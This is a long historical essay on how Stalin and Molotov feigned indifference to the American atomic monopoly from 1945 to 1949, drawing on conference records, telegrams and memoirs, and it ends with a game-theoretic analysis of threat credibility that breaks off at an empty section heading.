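# Stalin's show of indifference to the American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

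## The American monopoly and the disputes it hung over

Only the United States had atomic bombs between 16 July 1945, when American scientists set off a test device in the New Mexico desert, and 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in Kazakhstan. Historians call this period the atomic monopoly. During these years the two wartime allies fell out over the peace. Joseph Stalin and his ministers behaved in public as though the bomb made little difference to them, and Stalin told a British journalist in 1946 that it could frighten only people with weak nerves. In secret they were building one as fast as they could. Their conduct can fairly be called studied indifference, a deliberate show of unconcern about a threat they took seriously.

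The American public first learned that the monopoly was over on 23 September 1949, when President Harry Truman released a short written statement. Experts had expected a Soviet bomb around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (2025), so the timing was more of a shock than the existence of the bomb.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
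| 17 July – 2 August 1945 | American, British and Soviet leaders meet at Potsdam |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 8 August 1945 | The Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin orders a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb |
| 11 September – 2 October 1945 | The foreign ministers meet in London and fail to agree |
| 16–26 December 1945 | The American, British and Soviet ministers meet in Moscow |
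| June 1946 | United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy open |
| 10 February 1947 | The Allies sign peace treaties with Italy and four smaller states |
| June 1948 – May 1949 | Soviet forces blockade West Berlin |
| 4 April 1949 | Twelve Western states sign the treaty that founds NATO |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

### Who was bargaining, and over what

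Stalin headed both the Soviet government and the Communist Party, and he made all major foreign policy decisions. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, did the negotiating. Lavrentiy Beria oversaw the secret police, intelligence and, from the end of 1944, the bomb project. Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb when he became president on 12 April 1945, the day Franklin Roosevelt died. He chose James Byrnes, a former senator from South Carolina, as secretary of state. Henry Stimson, the elderly secretary of war, oversaw the American atomic project and retired in September 1945.

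At Potsdam, the leaders handed most of the peace settlement to a new Council of Foreign Ministers, made up of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China. According to the State Department's introduction to the Council's records, its first task was to prepare treaties with Italy, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland, and governments could refer other matters to it. The work was slow, and the 1946 Paris session alone took forty-two formal meetings and fifteen informal ones.

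The sharpest quarrel of 1945 was over who should govern Eastern Europe. The Red Army had driven the Germans out of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and governments friendly to Moscow had taken power there. According to the State Department's record of Potsdam, Stalin assured Truman that the governments in the defeated countries of the region were more democratic than Italy's. Truman replied that the United States could not recognise them until they were organised along democratic lines. The argument continued at the London conference in September. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, later told Parliament that the Americans would not negotiate a treaty with Romania until it had a broadly representative government, and that Bulgaria raised much the same issue (Hansard, 1945). Bevin proposed an independent inquiry into conditions in both countries. On 22 September Molotov objected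 to France and China taking part in discussion of these treaties, and the conference never recovered. Byrnes told American radio listeners on 5 October that it had "closed in a stalemate". The Soviet news agency TASS (1945) relayed the speech the next day in a secret digest.

Four armies occupied Germany, and the powers disagreed about how to run it and what to take from it. The Soviet Union, much of whose western territory was in ruins, wanted heavy reparations in machinery and goods, including some from its allies' zones. Reparations were still unsettled on 1 August, the day before Potsdam ended. The State Department's *Department of State Minutes* (1945) shows Byrnes going through a list of pending questions, finding the reparations committee still in session and moving to the next item.

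The positions were reversed in Japan, which American troops occupied and where the Soviet Union wanted a say. Roosevelt had promised Stalin the southern half of Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and rights over railways and ports in Manchuria in return for joining the war against Japan. In December 1945 the foreign ministers negotiated in Moscow over an Allied Council for Japan and a Far Eastern Commission.

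### Some terms for threats

In Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union already held the ground, and the United States wanted it to give something up. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone do something; pressure on Moscow to let non-Communists share power in Romania would be an example. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from doing something, as when Western governments later relied on the bomb to keep the Red Army from marching on Paris. Compellence is usually harder, because a government that gives up a position has visibly backed down, while one that stays where it is can claim it never meant to move.

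Either sort of threat needs credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry it out. On 5 October 1945 Truman complained to Harold Smith, the budget director, that some people understood only how many divisions one had. Smith answered that Truman had an atomic bomb up his sleeve. Truman agreed, but was not sure that it could ever be used. If Stalin had overheard this, any atomic threat over Bulgaria would have lost most of its credibility.

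Resolve is how much harm a party will risk or bear before it gives way. Stalin's remark about weak nerves was a claim about resolve, since it implied that Soviet nerves were strong. A counter-hostage is something the threatener values that the target can seize or harm by means other than those it is threatened with. Western Europe was the important counter-hostage here, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to answer an American one but had an army close enough to attack Western Europe.

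### Pressure without an explicit threat

Atomic diplomacy is the attempt, or suspected attempt, to win political concessions through possession of the bomb. The definition includes suspected attempts because explicit American threats are very hard to find in these years. The best-known candidate is a joke Byrnes made to Molotov at a reception during the London conference. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that Byrnes told Molotov to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket and let him have it.

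Official hints were milder. In a radio address on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman promised to keep the secret of the bomb for as long as the world remained lawless. He also said in the address that the Balkan countries were not to fall within any one power's sphere of influence. Truman did not connect the two statements, though a listener in Moscow easily could have. Newspapers made the connection themselves. When Bulgaria put off an election later that month, the *New York Herald Tribune* attributed the delay to Truman's firmness, the US Navy and the bomb.

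Direct talks might have cleared some of this up, but there were hardly any. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway finds it striking that Moscow and Washington had no substantive discussion about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. The one exception was Byrnes's proposal in December 1945 to set up a United Nations commission, which Holloway describes as little more than scheduling. Each government had to guess what the other intended, and Stalin guessed that the Americans would use the bomb to put political pressure on the Soviet Union.

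This was an accurate reading of Byrnes, but it gave Washington credit for a more organised policy than it had. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book of the same name, reports that American officials never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win Soviet concessions. The stockpile was also small. Some historians have gone further and argued that without explicit threats there was no atomic diplomacy at all, but that seems hasty given what Stimson and Byrnes privately hoped for.

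### What Stimson and Byrnes hoped for

On 14 May 1945, two months before the first atomic test, Secretary of War Stimson told his assistant secretary, John McCloy, that the United States held a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow. He reasoned that the Soviets needed American industry and that the Americans would soon have a unique weapon. The next day, looking ahead to Truman's meeting with Stalin, Stimson called the bomb the "master card". *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) includes both diary entries.

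By 6 June Stimson and Truman had agreed that any atomic partnership with the Soviet Union would depend on what the Soviets gave in return, and had named Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria as the problems to settle. Stimson's diary does not record either man discussing a threat to use the bomb on the Soviet Union. But the trade still involved a kind of pressure, because it would appeal to the Soviets only if they disliked living under an American monopoly.

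Historians still disagree about how far such hopes drove events. On 21 May, Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to delay the meeting with Stalin until July, when the atomic test would have taken place. As Burr notes, Gar Alperovitz treats this as evidence of atomic diplomacy, while Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that the timing of Potsdam had anything to do with intimidating the Soviets. Davies favoured friendship with Moscow and was not asking for a delay, so Truman had no obvious reason to invent this explanation. Still, waiting for the test does not show that Truman had decided to threaten anyone with the bomb.

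Byrnes expected more from the bomb and for longer. According to Truman's memoirs, Byrnes said in the spring of 1945 that it might let the United States dictate its own terms at the end of the war. On 4 September, a week before the London conference, Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was counting on having the bomb in his pocket to get through the conference. McCloy came away with the same impression from a long talk with Byrnes at about that time. Stimson and McCloy both disagreed with this approach, which might make them poor witnesses, but also means that Byrnes had nothing to gain by acting tough in front of them. Neither reported any idea of how the bomb was supposed to produce a treaty.

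By then Stimson had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, the day the Council opened, Stimson (1945) warned that relations with Moscow might be embittered beyond repair if the United States went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". The Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build a bomb. He proposed instead that the United States offer directly to stop work on the bomb as a weapon if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It might also impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed never to use one without the consent of the others. He thought it mattered less whether the Soviets caught up in four years, as they did, or in twenty than whether they would be willing partners by then.

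Byrnes held to his position even after the London talks had failed. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), from 10 October, he recalled begging Stimson not to recommend that Truman raise international consultation in a message to Congress. Byrnes said that before any international discussion of the bomb's future, "we must first see whether we can work out a decent peace".

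### How good the evidence is

Minutes like these are the strongest evidence, though they are slanted toward the country that kept them. The official four-power records of the Council are brief and cover only decisions, so much of what Molotov is supposed to have said comes from American notes of an interpreter's English. Telegrams are more reliable on events than on motives. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled in November 1945 that the bomb must have revived an old Soviet feeling of insecurity. The inference was reasonable, but he based it on Molotov's manner, some Bulgarian election posters and the word of one former Communist.

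Stimson's diary is close to events and unusually full, but many of its statements are veiled or guarded, according to the archivists' guide that Cengage distributes. The diary is also more reliable about Stimson than about Truman, who sometimes agreed with him politely and then did something else.

Memoirs need the most care as evidence. On 24 July 1945, at Potsdam, Truman walked over to Stalin and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman later wrote that Stalin hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Anthony Eden, then British foreign secretary, was standing nearby and remembered only a "thank you", while Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod and no words. Since the three witnesses disagree about such a short reply, a memoir written decades later is weak evidence of what Stalin privately felt.

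Soviet documents were almost entirely closed until the late 1980s. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that his early work on the Soviet military relied on official statements, opaque military writing and what the American government chose to release. He later drew on interviews with Soviet bomb scientists. The large releases from Russian archives came only after his book was published, and Holloway thinks they would change some details but not the fundamental story. They contain much more about what Stalin ordered than about what he feared. Stalin kept no diary, and the people around him had good reason not to write down his fears.

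## What Soviet leaders said and did to appear unconcerned

A government that pretends to be indifferent to a threat knows about it and takes it seriously, but outsiders see only its apparent unconcern and can easily mistake it for ignorance or real indifference.

Ignorance looks much the same as studied indifference, since someone who has never heard of an atomic bomb will stay relaxed when it comes up in conversation. Someone who is really calm knows about the threat but has concluded that it is not very dangerous, so he will not spend much on meeting it. A person in denial knows the facts but cannot bring himself to believe them, and he makes no preparations either. Bluffing about one's own weapons is different because it requires a false claim about an arsenal, which a spy may one day expose. Spies have a much harder time checking studied indifference, because it involves a claim about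 nerves.

What Soviet leaders did in private is the best evidence of whether their unconcern came from ignorance, denial or real calm, or was a pretence. Stalin ordered his crash programme to build the bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, so he was neither ignorant of the bomb nor in denial about it. Real calm is harder to rule out. The historian Sergey Radchenko argues in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that Stalin wanted the bomb as the status symbol of a great power and was far less impressed by its military usefulness. Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in September 1945 Yakov Malik, the ambassador to Japan, reported that the tram tracks had survived and that Japanese newspapers had exaggerated the damage. Stalin knew of these reports, and they may well have reassured him.

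Stalin could have sincerely doubted that a few bombs would defeat the Soviet Union and still have worried about what the Americans would use them to demand, or how many they would have in five years. For most of the monopoly he was probably partly calm and partly acting, so the same dismissive remark could express his real view of war while hiding his worry about diplomacy.

### Stalin's reply at Potsdam

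On the evening of 24 July 1945, Truman walked around the conference table to tell Stalin about the new weapon. He left his own interpreter, Charles Bohlen, behind because he did not want the news to seem momentous. Nobody has found an official record of the conversation, and the State Department's *Editor’s Note* prints four recollections instead.

Truman remembered that Stalin showed no special interest. Byrnes, who rode back with Truman afterwards, remembered a more specific account, in which Truman told Stalin that the Americans had a new bomb, far more destructive than any other, and would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. According to Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, Truman thought Stalin had no idea what he was being told. Churchill, watching closely from about five yards away, thought Stalin looked delighted. While they waited for their cars, Churchill asked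 Truman how it had gone, and Truman replied, "He never asked a question."

Byrnes and Leahy were largely repeating Truman, so there are fewer independent witnesses than it seems. Churchill formed his own impression, but only from seeing Stalin's face. Delight differs from a lack of interest, though either would have persuaded an onlooker that Stalin was not alarmed.

The Soviet accounts are quite different. Marshal Georgy Zhukov believed that Truman's aim in approaching Stalin was "political blackmail", and that Stalin did not show his feelings. *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, also cites Molotov, who recalled that Truman never used the word "atomic" but that "we got the point at once". Molotov is a poor witness to the conversation because he said he was part of it and nobody else remembered him there, but Stalin very probably told him about it soon afterwards.

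Zhukov's suspicion had some basis. Churchill had at first resisted telling the Soviets anything, but after the successful test in New Mexico, Stimson wrote in his diary that Churchill was inclined to use the news as an argument in the negotiations.

Soviet intelligence began collecting material on British and American atomic research in 1941, and Stalin's wartime defence committee authorised a small Soviet project in September 1942. Truman was therefore wrong when he insisted, as late as 1959, that Stalin had known no more about the bomb than the man in the moon. On 7 August 1945, the day after Hiroshima, Molotov told Ambassador Harriman that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to. Harriman saw "something like a smirk" on his face and concluded that the bomb had been no secret to the Soviets. He thought only the success of the July test might have surprised Stalin.

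Stalin probably understood at once what Truman was talking about, but not how much it would matter. According to Zhukov, Stalin said on the evening of the conversation that they must talk to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, about speeding up the work. Yet he did not set up the crash programme until 20 August, nearly four weeks later and after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Byrnes, who still maintained in 1958 that Stalin had missed the importance of the news, may have been partly right.

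Zhukov thought the mild reply was a deliberate show, but there are more ordinary explanations. Truman had tried to sound casual, and a casual answer was a natural response. Byrnes suggested in 1947 that the Soviets were so secretive about their own weapons that they thought it improper to ask about anyone else's. Stalin also had a practical reason to ask nothing, since a well-informed question might have exposed his spies. And he had some reason to be less pleased than he looked. He was about to enter the war against Japan in return for territory, and a weapon that ended the war early might make the Americans feel they owed him less. The evidence rules out ignorance and makes a pose likely, but he may have been posing more to protect secrets than to resist pressure.

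### The telegrams to London

Stalin normally gave Molotov his orders in person, and nobody wrote them down. When Molotov went to London in September 1945 for the first meeting of the Council of Foreign Ministers, the two men had to telegraph each other instead, often more than once a day. The Russian historian Vladimir Pechatnov published long extracts from the correspondence in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (1999).

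On 12 September, the second day of the conference, Stalin was already preparing for it to fail. He told Molotov to stand firm on Romania and make no concessions. If the Allies held out, Molotov could hint that Moscow might refuse to sign a treaty with Italy, which the Allies badly wanted. The next day Stalin considered what would happen if they signed with Italy anyway. "So what?" he wrote. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would then have a precedent for making its own treaties with the countries it occupied, and that it should not fear a conference that ended without decisions.

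Stalin also wanted Molotov to ask for a Soviet trusteeship over Tripolitania, in western Libya, with the right to keep a limited number of warships in its ports. Britain regarded the Mediterranean as vital to its security and refused. As his one concession to the British, Stalin was willing to let a Soviet football team and an opera and ballet company visit Britain.

A week into the conference, Molotov (1945), in *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR*, reported attempts "to intimidate us". He explained that the other four delegations had been acting as though they could settle matters among themselves. He was not referring to the bomb, although Byrnes had hoped to gain from it. Nothing had come of the attempts, he wrote, because the four could not decide anything without the Soviet Union.

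Stalin was less relaxed about the other four. On 21 September he angrily reprimanded Molotov for letting France and China join the discussion of treaties that did not concern them, so Molotov reversed himself the next day. Truman appealed directly to Stalin, and Molotov commented that the message "smacks a bit of panic".

On 26 September Byrnes offered to accept the Soviet procedure for the treaties if Molotov agreed to a wider peace conference. Stalin took this to mean that the Americans did not want to leave London empty-handed. "The Allies are pressing on you to break your will," he wrote to Molotov on 27 September, and he told him to show complete firmness. Molotov was to hold out even if Byrnes offered concessions, because Stalin thought they would be bait for more serious Soviet ones. If the conference failed, in Stalin's view, the failure would be Byrnes's and they need not grieve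 over it.

In *Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR, V.M. Molotov* (1945), Molotov agreed the next day that failure was better than large concessions. He was still willing to make a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan. He also told Stalin that the Soviets could put pressure on the Americans, since Byrnes wanted to go home with a success. Molotov thus saw the United States as the side that needed something, even though it was the only country with atomic bombs. When the talks were collapsing on 2 October, Stalin told him to take it easy: "We will lose nothing, only they will."

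### Were the telegrams about the bomb?

Pechatnov thinks that Stalin's instincts led him to be extra pushy and tough in London, as the best way to devalue the Americans' "new atomic ace". This is his own interpretation, since none of the telegrams he quotes mentions the bomb. He acknowledges that the correspondence contains no explicit reference to American atomic diplomacy. He attributes this to Stalin and Molotov's concentration on the conference agenda, which did not include the bomb, and to their skill at keeping issues separate.

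Stalin gave the order to be adamant in response to Byrnes's offer about procedure, and nothing in it suggests that he had heard about Byrnes's hip-pocket joke. Radchenko connects the two more closely by telling the story of the joke and then quoting the order, so that Stalin seems to be answering the threat.

Some evidence also suggests that Stalin would have been difficult in London even without the bomb. Soviet diplomats had first asked for a share of Italy's colonies in June 1945, a month before the first atomic test. Molotov already had instructions before the conference started to hold up the Italian treaty for the sake of the Balkan ones. Stalin also cared a great deal about Romania for reasons unrelated to atomic weapons.

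The bomb was certainly on Stalin's mind that autumn. Three weeks before the London conference opened, he had created a special committee under Beria to build one. His files include a secret TASS press digest from 12 October on the American refusal to share technical information about the bomb. Some Americans suspected that the bomb had affected the conference. A press report from that month in the Wilson Center Digital Archive quotes Carl Hatch, a senator from New Mexico, asking who knew what influence it had had there.

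The pose does not explain the silence in the telegrams, because they were secret and Stalin had no Western audience to impress. Pechatnov's reading is plausible, but the telegrams are not enough to confirm or reject it.

Stalin's words to his closest colleagues are evidence that he cared about appearing calm. On 9 December 1945, looking back on the autumn, he told them that they could achieve nothing serious with America and Britain if they began to "give in to intimidation or betray uncertainty". He treated merely showing uncertainty as a mistake as serious as giving in. He was describing what Soviet leaders called a war of nerves, a contest of pressure short of fighting, in which yielding invites more pressure.

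Stalin treated composure in front of foreigners as a matter of discipline, and he would have demanded some of it even without the atomic bomb. In November Molotov relaxed the censorship of foreign correspondents in Moscow, and some of them reported this as a sign of a softer policy. Stalin accused him of caring more about winning popularity in certain foreign circles than about the interests of the state. He had three colleagues summon Molotov and read the accusation aloud to him, and they reported that Molotov shed some tears. In his message of 9 December Stalin added that Molotov had hoped to placate the Americans and British while the foreign press was proclaiming that the Russians were caving in. A few weeks earlier Stalin had complained about Soviet officials who went into "infantile ecstasy" when Churchill or Truman praised them and lost heart when the same men criticised them.

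Stalin wanted his diplomats to appear calm, but he also let them make concessions. In November 1946 Molotov was in New York for the final round of talks on the peace treaties and for the United Nations General Assembly. Stalin noticed how often Molotov was speaking there, told him that he seemed nervous, and advised him to behave more calmly. That same week he told Molotov to make "all possible concessions" to Byrnes so that they could finish the treaties, which by then gave Moscow most of what it wanted. Byrnes attributed the concessions to his own firmness.

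### Jokes in London and Moscow

In public Stalin was silent about the bomb that autumn, and Molotov joked about it. According to *Man of the Hour*, Jennet Conant's biography of her grandfather, the chemist James Conant, the Soviets in London made fun of the metaphorical bulge the bomb made in Byrnes's jacket at social gatherings, but would not discuss the weapon seriously in formal sessions. Joking let Molotov show he had noticed the bomb without appearing to worry about it. The jokes also made it hard for Byrnes to press the point, since he could hardly answer a joke with an ultimatum, and the nearest he came was a joke of his own.

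Stalin made his remark about frightening the weak-willed in September 1946, although the biography places it in late 1945. The Soviet show of indifference in late 1945 therefore consisted mostly of Molotov's manner.

Byrnes tried a more direct approach at the Moscow meeting in December. He put his plan for a United Nations commission on atomic energy at the top of his proposed agenda. He also took along an expert, Conant, the president of Harvard, who had helped direct the American bomb project. Molotov sent his own suggestions for the agenda on 7 December. Harriman (1945) replied in *The American Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the People’s Commissar* that Byrnes had no objection to moving atomic energy from first place to last. Harriman had already assured Molotov in conversation, as he reported to the State Department, that Byrnes would discuss it whenever Molotov wished.

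Molotov was in no hurry to discuss atomic energy. When Bevin opened one session by inviting discussion of it, Molotov asked when they would get to north China, according to the American minutes published by the State Department.

Conant expected technical questions but got none, and no Soviet scientist sought him out, although the local press had covered his arrival at length. Over dinner Molotov suggested that Conant might lecture on atomic energy at Moscow's university, but he withdrew the invitation the next day, saying he had no authority to make it and had only been trying to be pleasant. *Man of the Hour* explains the scientists' silence as a precaution, because a Soviet physicist talking to Conant might have revealed how hard his colleagues were working on a bomb. If so, the apparent indifference was partly a by-product of secrecy, as it may have been at Potsdam.

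Molotov had put atomic energy last on the agenda, but Soviet officials had read the American proposal carefully and wanted changes. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) shows Byrnes going through the Soviet amendments on 23 December. He accepted one that made the new commission report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The next evening Stalin gave a dinner in the Kremlin. Molotov, who was proposing the toasts, announced that everyone had now drunk enough to speak of secret matters. He turned to Conant and said that Conant was perhaps carrying a bit of the atomic bomb in his waistcoat pocket and could blow them all to tiny pieces with it. Stalin jumped up and interrupted him, saying that this was too serious a matter to joke about. He praised Conant and the other scientists, hoped that everyone would work together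 to use the invention for peaceful ends, and drank to Conant's health. Molotov stood there without changing his expression.

Some of the American and British guests wondered whether Stalin and Molotov had staged it. Pechatnov doubts this, since Stalin had been humiliating Molotov in private all autumn. He agrees with Bohlen, who was there, that Stalin changed course without warning Molotov. Bohlen also wrote that from that moment Stalin gave the bomb the serious consideration it deserved. Pechatnov corrects him on this point, because Beria's committee had already been at work for four months.

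Bohlen's mistake is evidence of how the posture looked from outside. He was an experienced diplomat who spoke Russian, yet he took the earlier jokes for a real failure to grasp the bomb's importance. So when Stalin's tone changed, he thought Stalin had changed his mind.

### The answers to Alexander Werth

Stalin first professed indifference to the American atomic monopoly in his own words in September 1946. Alexander Werth, the Moscow correspondent of the *Sunday Times*, sent him questions in writing, which gave Stalin time to consider his answers. The Soviet press printed them on 24 September, and the American embassy cabled a translation to Washington the same day (Durbrow, 1946, *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*).

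Most of the answers were soothing. Stalin said that he saw no real danger of a new war, that he "unqualifiedly" believed in lasting cooperation with the Western democracies, and that he hoped for closer political, trade and cultural ties with Britain. He ruled out using Germany against Western Europe because, he said, it would go against basic Soviet interests. He did not think that Britain and America could surround the Soviet Union with hostile capitalist states even if they wanted to, and he would not say that they wanted to. He called it absurd to claim that Moscow dictated policy to the communist parties of Western Europe. But he agreed that a speedy American withdrawal from China was vital for peace.

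Werth asked whether the American monopoly of the atomic bomb was one of the main threats to peace. Stalin replied that he did not think the bomb as serious a force as certain politicians did. Atomic bombs "are designed to frighten the weak-nerved", he said, but were quite insufficient to decide the outcome of a war. He conceded that the monopoly created a threat, but said there were at least two remedies: the monopoly could not last long, and the use of the bomb would be prohibited.

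One claim in this short answer, that bombs could not decide a war, may well have been sincere, since Stalin told a Polish communist much the same in private. The claim is also ambiguous, because "insufficient" could mean that the bombs were too weak or that there were too few of them. The other English version, in Stalin (1946), *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth*, has the same ambiguity. A shortage would end as American factories made more bombs, but a weakness in the weapon itself would remain.

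Stalin's remark about weak nerves invited any foreign minister who might feel nervous about the bomb to see this as a personal failing. He had used the same idea in his first answer, when he said that people were talking about a new war partly to frighten naive politicians in other countries and so help their own governments win concessions from them. He saw both the war scare and the bomb as forms of intimidation that worked only on people who let themselves be frightened.

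Stalin's admission that the monopoly was a threat is hard to reconcile with his show of unconcern, and people who quote the interview tend to leave it out. It shows that he was not in denial about the danger. He may have had little choice but to admit it, because Soviet diplomats were then arguing at the United Nations for a ban on atomic weapons, and showing no concern at all would have weakened their case.

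The first remedy Stalin gave Werth, that the monopoly could not last long, was more than a guess. In January 1946 he had met Kurchatov and urged him to build a bomb quickly and crudely, without looking for an original Russian design. The Soviet test came less than three years after the interview. Stalin was not yet bluffing, because he was hinting at a real project and claimed nothing false about it.

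### Molotov's open secret

Secondhand accounts of the Soviet position were less careful. The Royal Irish Academy's edition of Irish diplomatic papers includes one from an informant in London in December 1945. He said the Russians knew everything about the bomb except how to put the parts together, and expected to work that out in the next few months. He said they therefore regarded Western atomic policy as a not very intelligent effort at power politics. The scorn resembles that of Molotov's jokes, but here it rested on a claim about Soviet weapons that was wrong by more than three years. Nobody knows whether a Soviet official planted the story, believed it, or had nothing to do with it.

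Molotov himself went further in November 1947, when relations had worsened a great deal. In March Truman had asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey and had promised American support to free peoples resisting outside pressure or armed minorities, a policy that became known as the Truman Doctrine. Molotov treated the new American confidence as a sign of weakness. He told the party elite at the Bolshoi Theatre that a sort of new religion had gripped the expansionist circles of the United States. He said they had no faith in their own internal strength, so they put their faith in the secret of the atomic bomb, "even though it has long since ceased to be a secret".

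Molotov's audience beamed at each other in relief, according to TIME's *ATOMIC AGE*, as though to say that now they had it too. American editors ran the kind of headlines they usually kept for catastrophes. TIME was unimpressed, pointing out that the American government had published the basic science in August 1945 and that American scientists had been saying for two years that there was no single secret. The Soviet Union might still lack a long list of industrial techniques. The *Manchester Guardian* thought Molotov's aggressive tone might show more weakness than strength.

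TIME was not a neutral observer of communists, but if its description of relieved smiles in the theatre is right, the people there had been more worried about the bomb than the official line allowed. People who really believed that the bomb frightened only those with weak nerves would have had less reason to look relieved.

Molotov's sentence was true if "secret" meant the scientific principles, which Soviet physicists understood, but false if he meant that the Soviet Union could make a bomb, because its first test was still almost two years away. He left the meaning unclear, and many listeners believed that the Soviet Union could make one. His earlier jokes to Byrnes and Conant had implied only that he was not afraid of American bombs, but now he was bluffing, by letting people believe that there were Soviet ones.

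When Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, TASS replied that Molotov's 1947 speech had meant that the Soviet Union already had the atomic weapon.

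## Why hiding fear can weaken a threat

A government usually makes a threat only if it expects the other side to give way, since a failed threat is embarrassing at best. Visible fear raises that expectation. So does a concession, because a government that has given way under pressure once looks more likely to do so again. A government that wants to face fewer threats should therefore hide its fear and concede nothing under pressure.

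In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, David Holloway says that Stalin saw Hiroshima partly as an attempt to make the Soviet Union more compliant over the settlement of Europe. In Holloway's account, Stalin expected the Americans to take any concession as a sign that atomic diplomacy was working and then ask for more, so he decided to be difficult, if anything more so than before. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* calls this policy "tenacity and steadfastness", Stalin's own phrase from his message of 9 December 1945. According to a passage of Holloway's book quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, the policy was meant to ensure that the United States "did not derive political benefit" from its atomic monopoly while it lasted.

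This is Holloway's reconstruction, and the best evidence for it, the message of 9 December, dates from two months after the London conference failed. In Holloway's account, Stalin also went further than the argument requires. He could have hidden his fear by behaving as he would have if there had been no bomb. But the Americans could not know how he would have behaved then, so he may have thought it safer to overdo it.

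### What a threat is worth

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described coercion as a game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener punishes resistance or accepts it. Punishment usually hurts the threatener too, which makes most threats a little implausible. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, includes this in its definition of extortion, under which the extorter would rather never have made the threat than carry it out.

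*Credible Threats* (2025) describes a game in which one player can share, which earns him 7 and the other player 13, or grab. If he grabs, she can accept, which gives him 17 and her 3, or punish him, which leaves both with nothing. She would like to threaten punishment, but she would lose 3 by carrying it out. Standard game theory therefore predicts that he will ignore her threat, but the paper disputes this. An atomic attack over the government of Bulgaria would have been a punishment of this sort. If Moscow had refused an American threat in 1945, Washington would most likely have let the matter drop.

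The threatener's decision then comes down to a simple sum. Let V be what the threatener gains if the target yields, and c what it loses if the target refuses and it drops the threat. That loss includes the embarrassment and the doubts that others will have about its next threat. If p is the chance that the target yields, the threat is worth on average

pV − (1 − p)c

and this is positive when p is greater than c/(V + c).

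If the threatener gains V = 10 when the target yields and loses c = 5 when it refuses, the threat is worth making only if the chance of yielding is above 5/15, or one third. At an estimated chance of 0.5, the threat is worth 5 − 2.5 = +2.5, but at 0.2 it is worth 2 − 4 = −2. A target that lowers the threatener's estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore makes the threat a bad idea, even without a weapon of its own.

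The units are arbitrary, and nobody could say what a new government in Romania was worth to Byrnes. But the formula shows how much the threshold depends on c, the loss if a threat fails. If c falls from 5 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/11, about 9%, and almost any target is worth trying to threaten. Byrnes's joke about the bomb in his hip pocket was close to this case, since he lost almost nothing when it didn't frighten Molotov. A show of indifference can therefore do little to prevent hints. It should work better against an ultimatum, which a government cannot quietly withdraw.

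### If everyone acts calm

The main objection is that a frightened government can easily act calm and has at least as much reason to do so as a steady one. If both act calm, the threatener cannot tell from their calmness which kind it faces.

Suppose frightened targets yield to 80% of threats and steady ones to 10%, and the threatener cannot tell them apart. If it thinks 40% of such targets are frightened, it should estimate the chance of success at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. This is above the one third needed to make the threat worthwhile, so the threat is still worth making. If it thinks 30% are frightened, the chance is 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, and the threat is not worth making. The decision depends on what the threatener believed beforehand, and the show of calm has not changed that belief.

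| What the threatener knows | Chance that the target yields | Average value of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| The target is frightened | 0.80 | +7.0 |
| Everyone acts calm, and 40% are frightened | 0.38 | +0.7 |
| Everyone acts calm, and 30% are frightened | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| The target is steady | 0.10 | −3.5 |

The objection is correct about calmness, but a frightened target still gains by hiding its fear. If it shows fear, the threatener will put the chance of success at 0.8. If it acts calm, the threatener has to treat it as an average case and may leave it alone. Acting calm hides fear without proving steadiness. Steady targets therefore lose, because the threatener puts the chance of success at 0.31 or 0.38 when it is really 0.1. They need to do something that a frightened target would not copy.

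Words may also matter more than this simple model allows. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a threatened state that can arm, seek new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. Because hostile words can provoke responses that harm the speaker, other states have some reason to believe them. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter 2011) found that players in laboratory games could deter challengers in the early rounds with threats that had no direct effect on payoffs. Both results concern fairly explicit statements, though, and a show of indifference is much vaguer than a threat.

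### Acts that a frightened government would avoid

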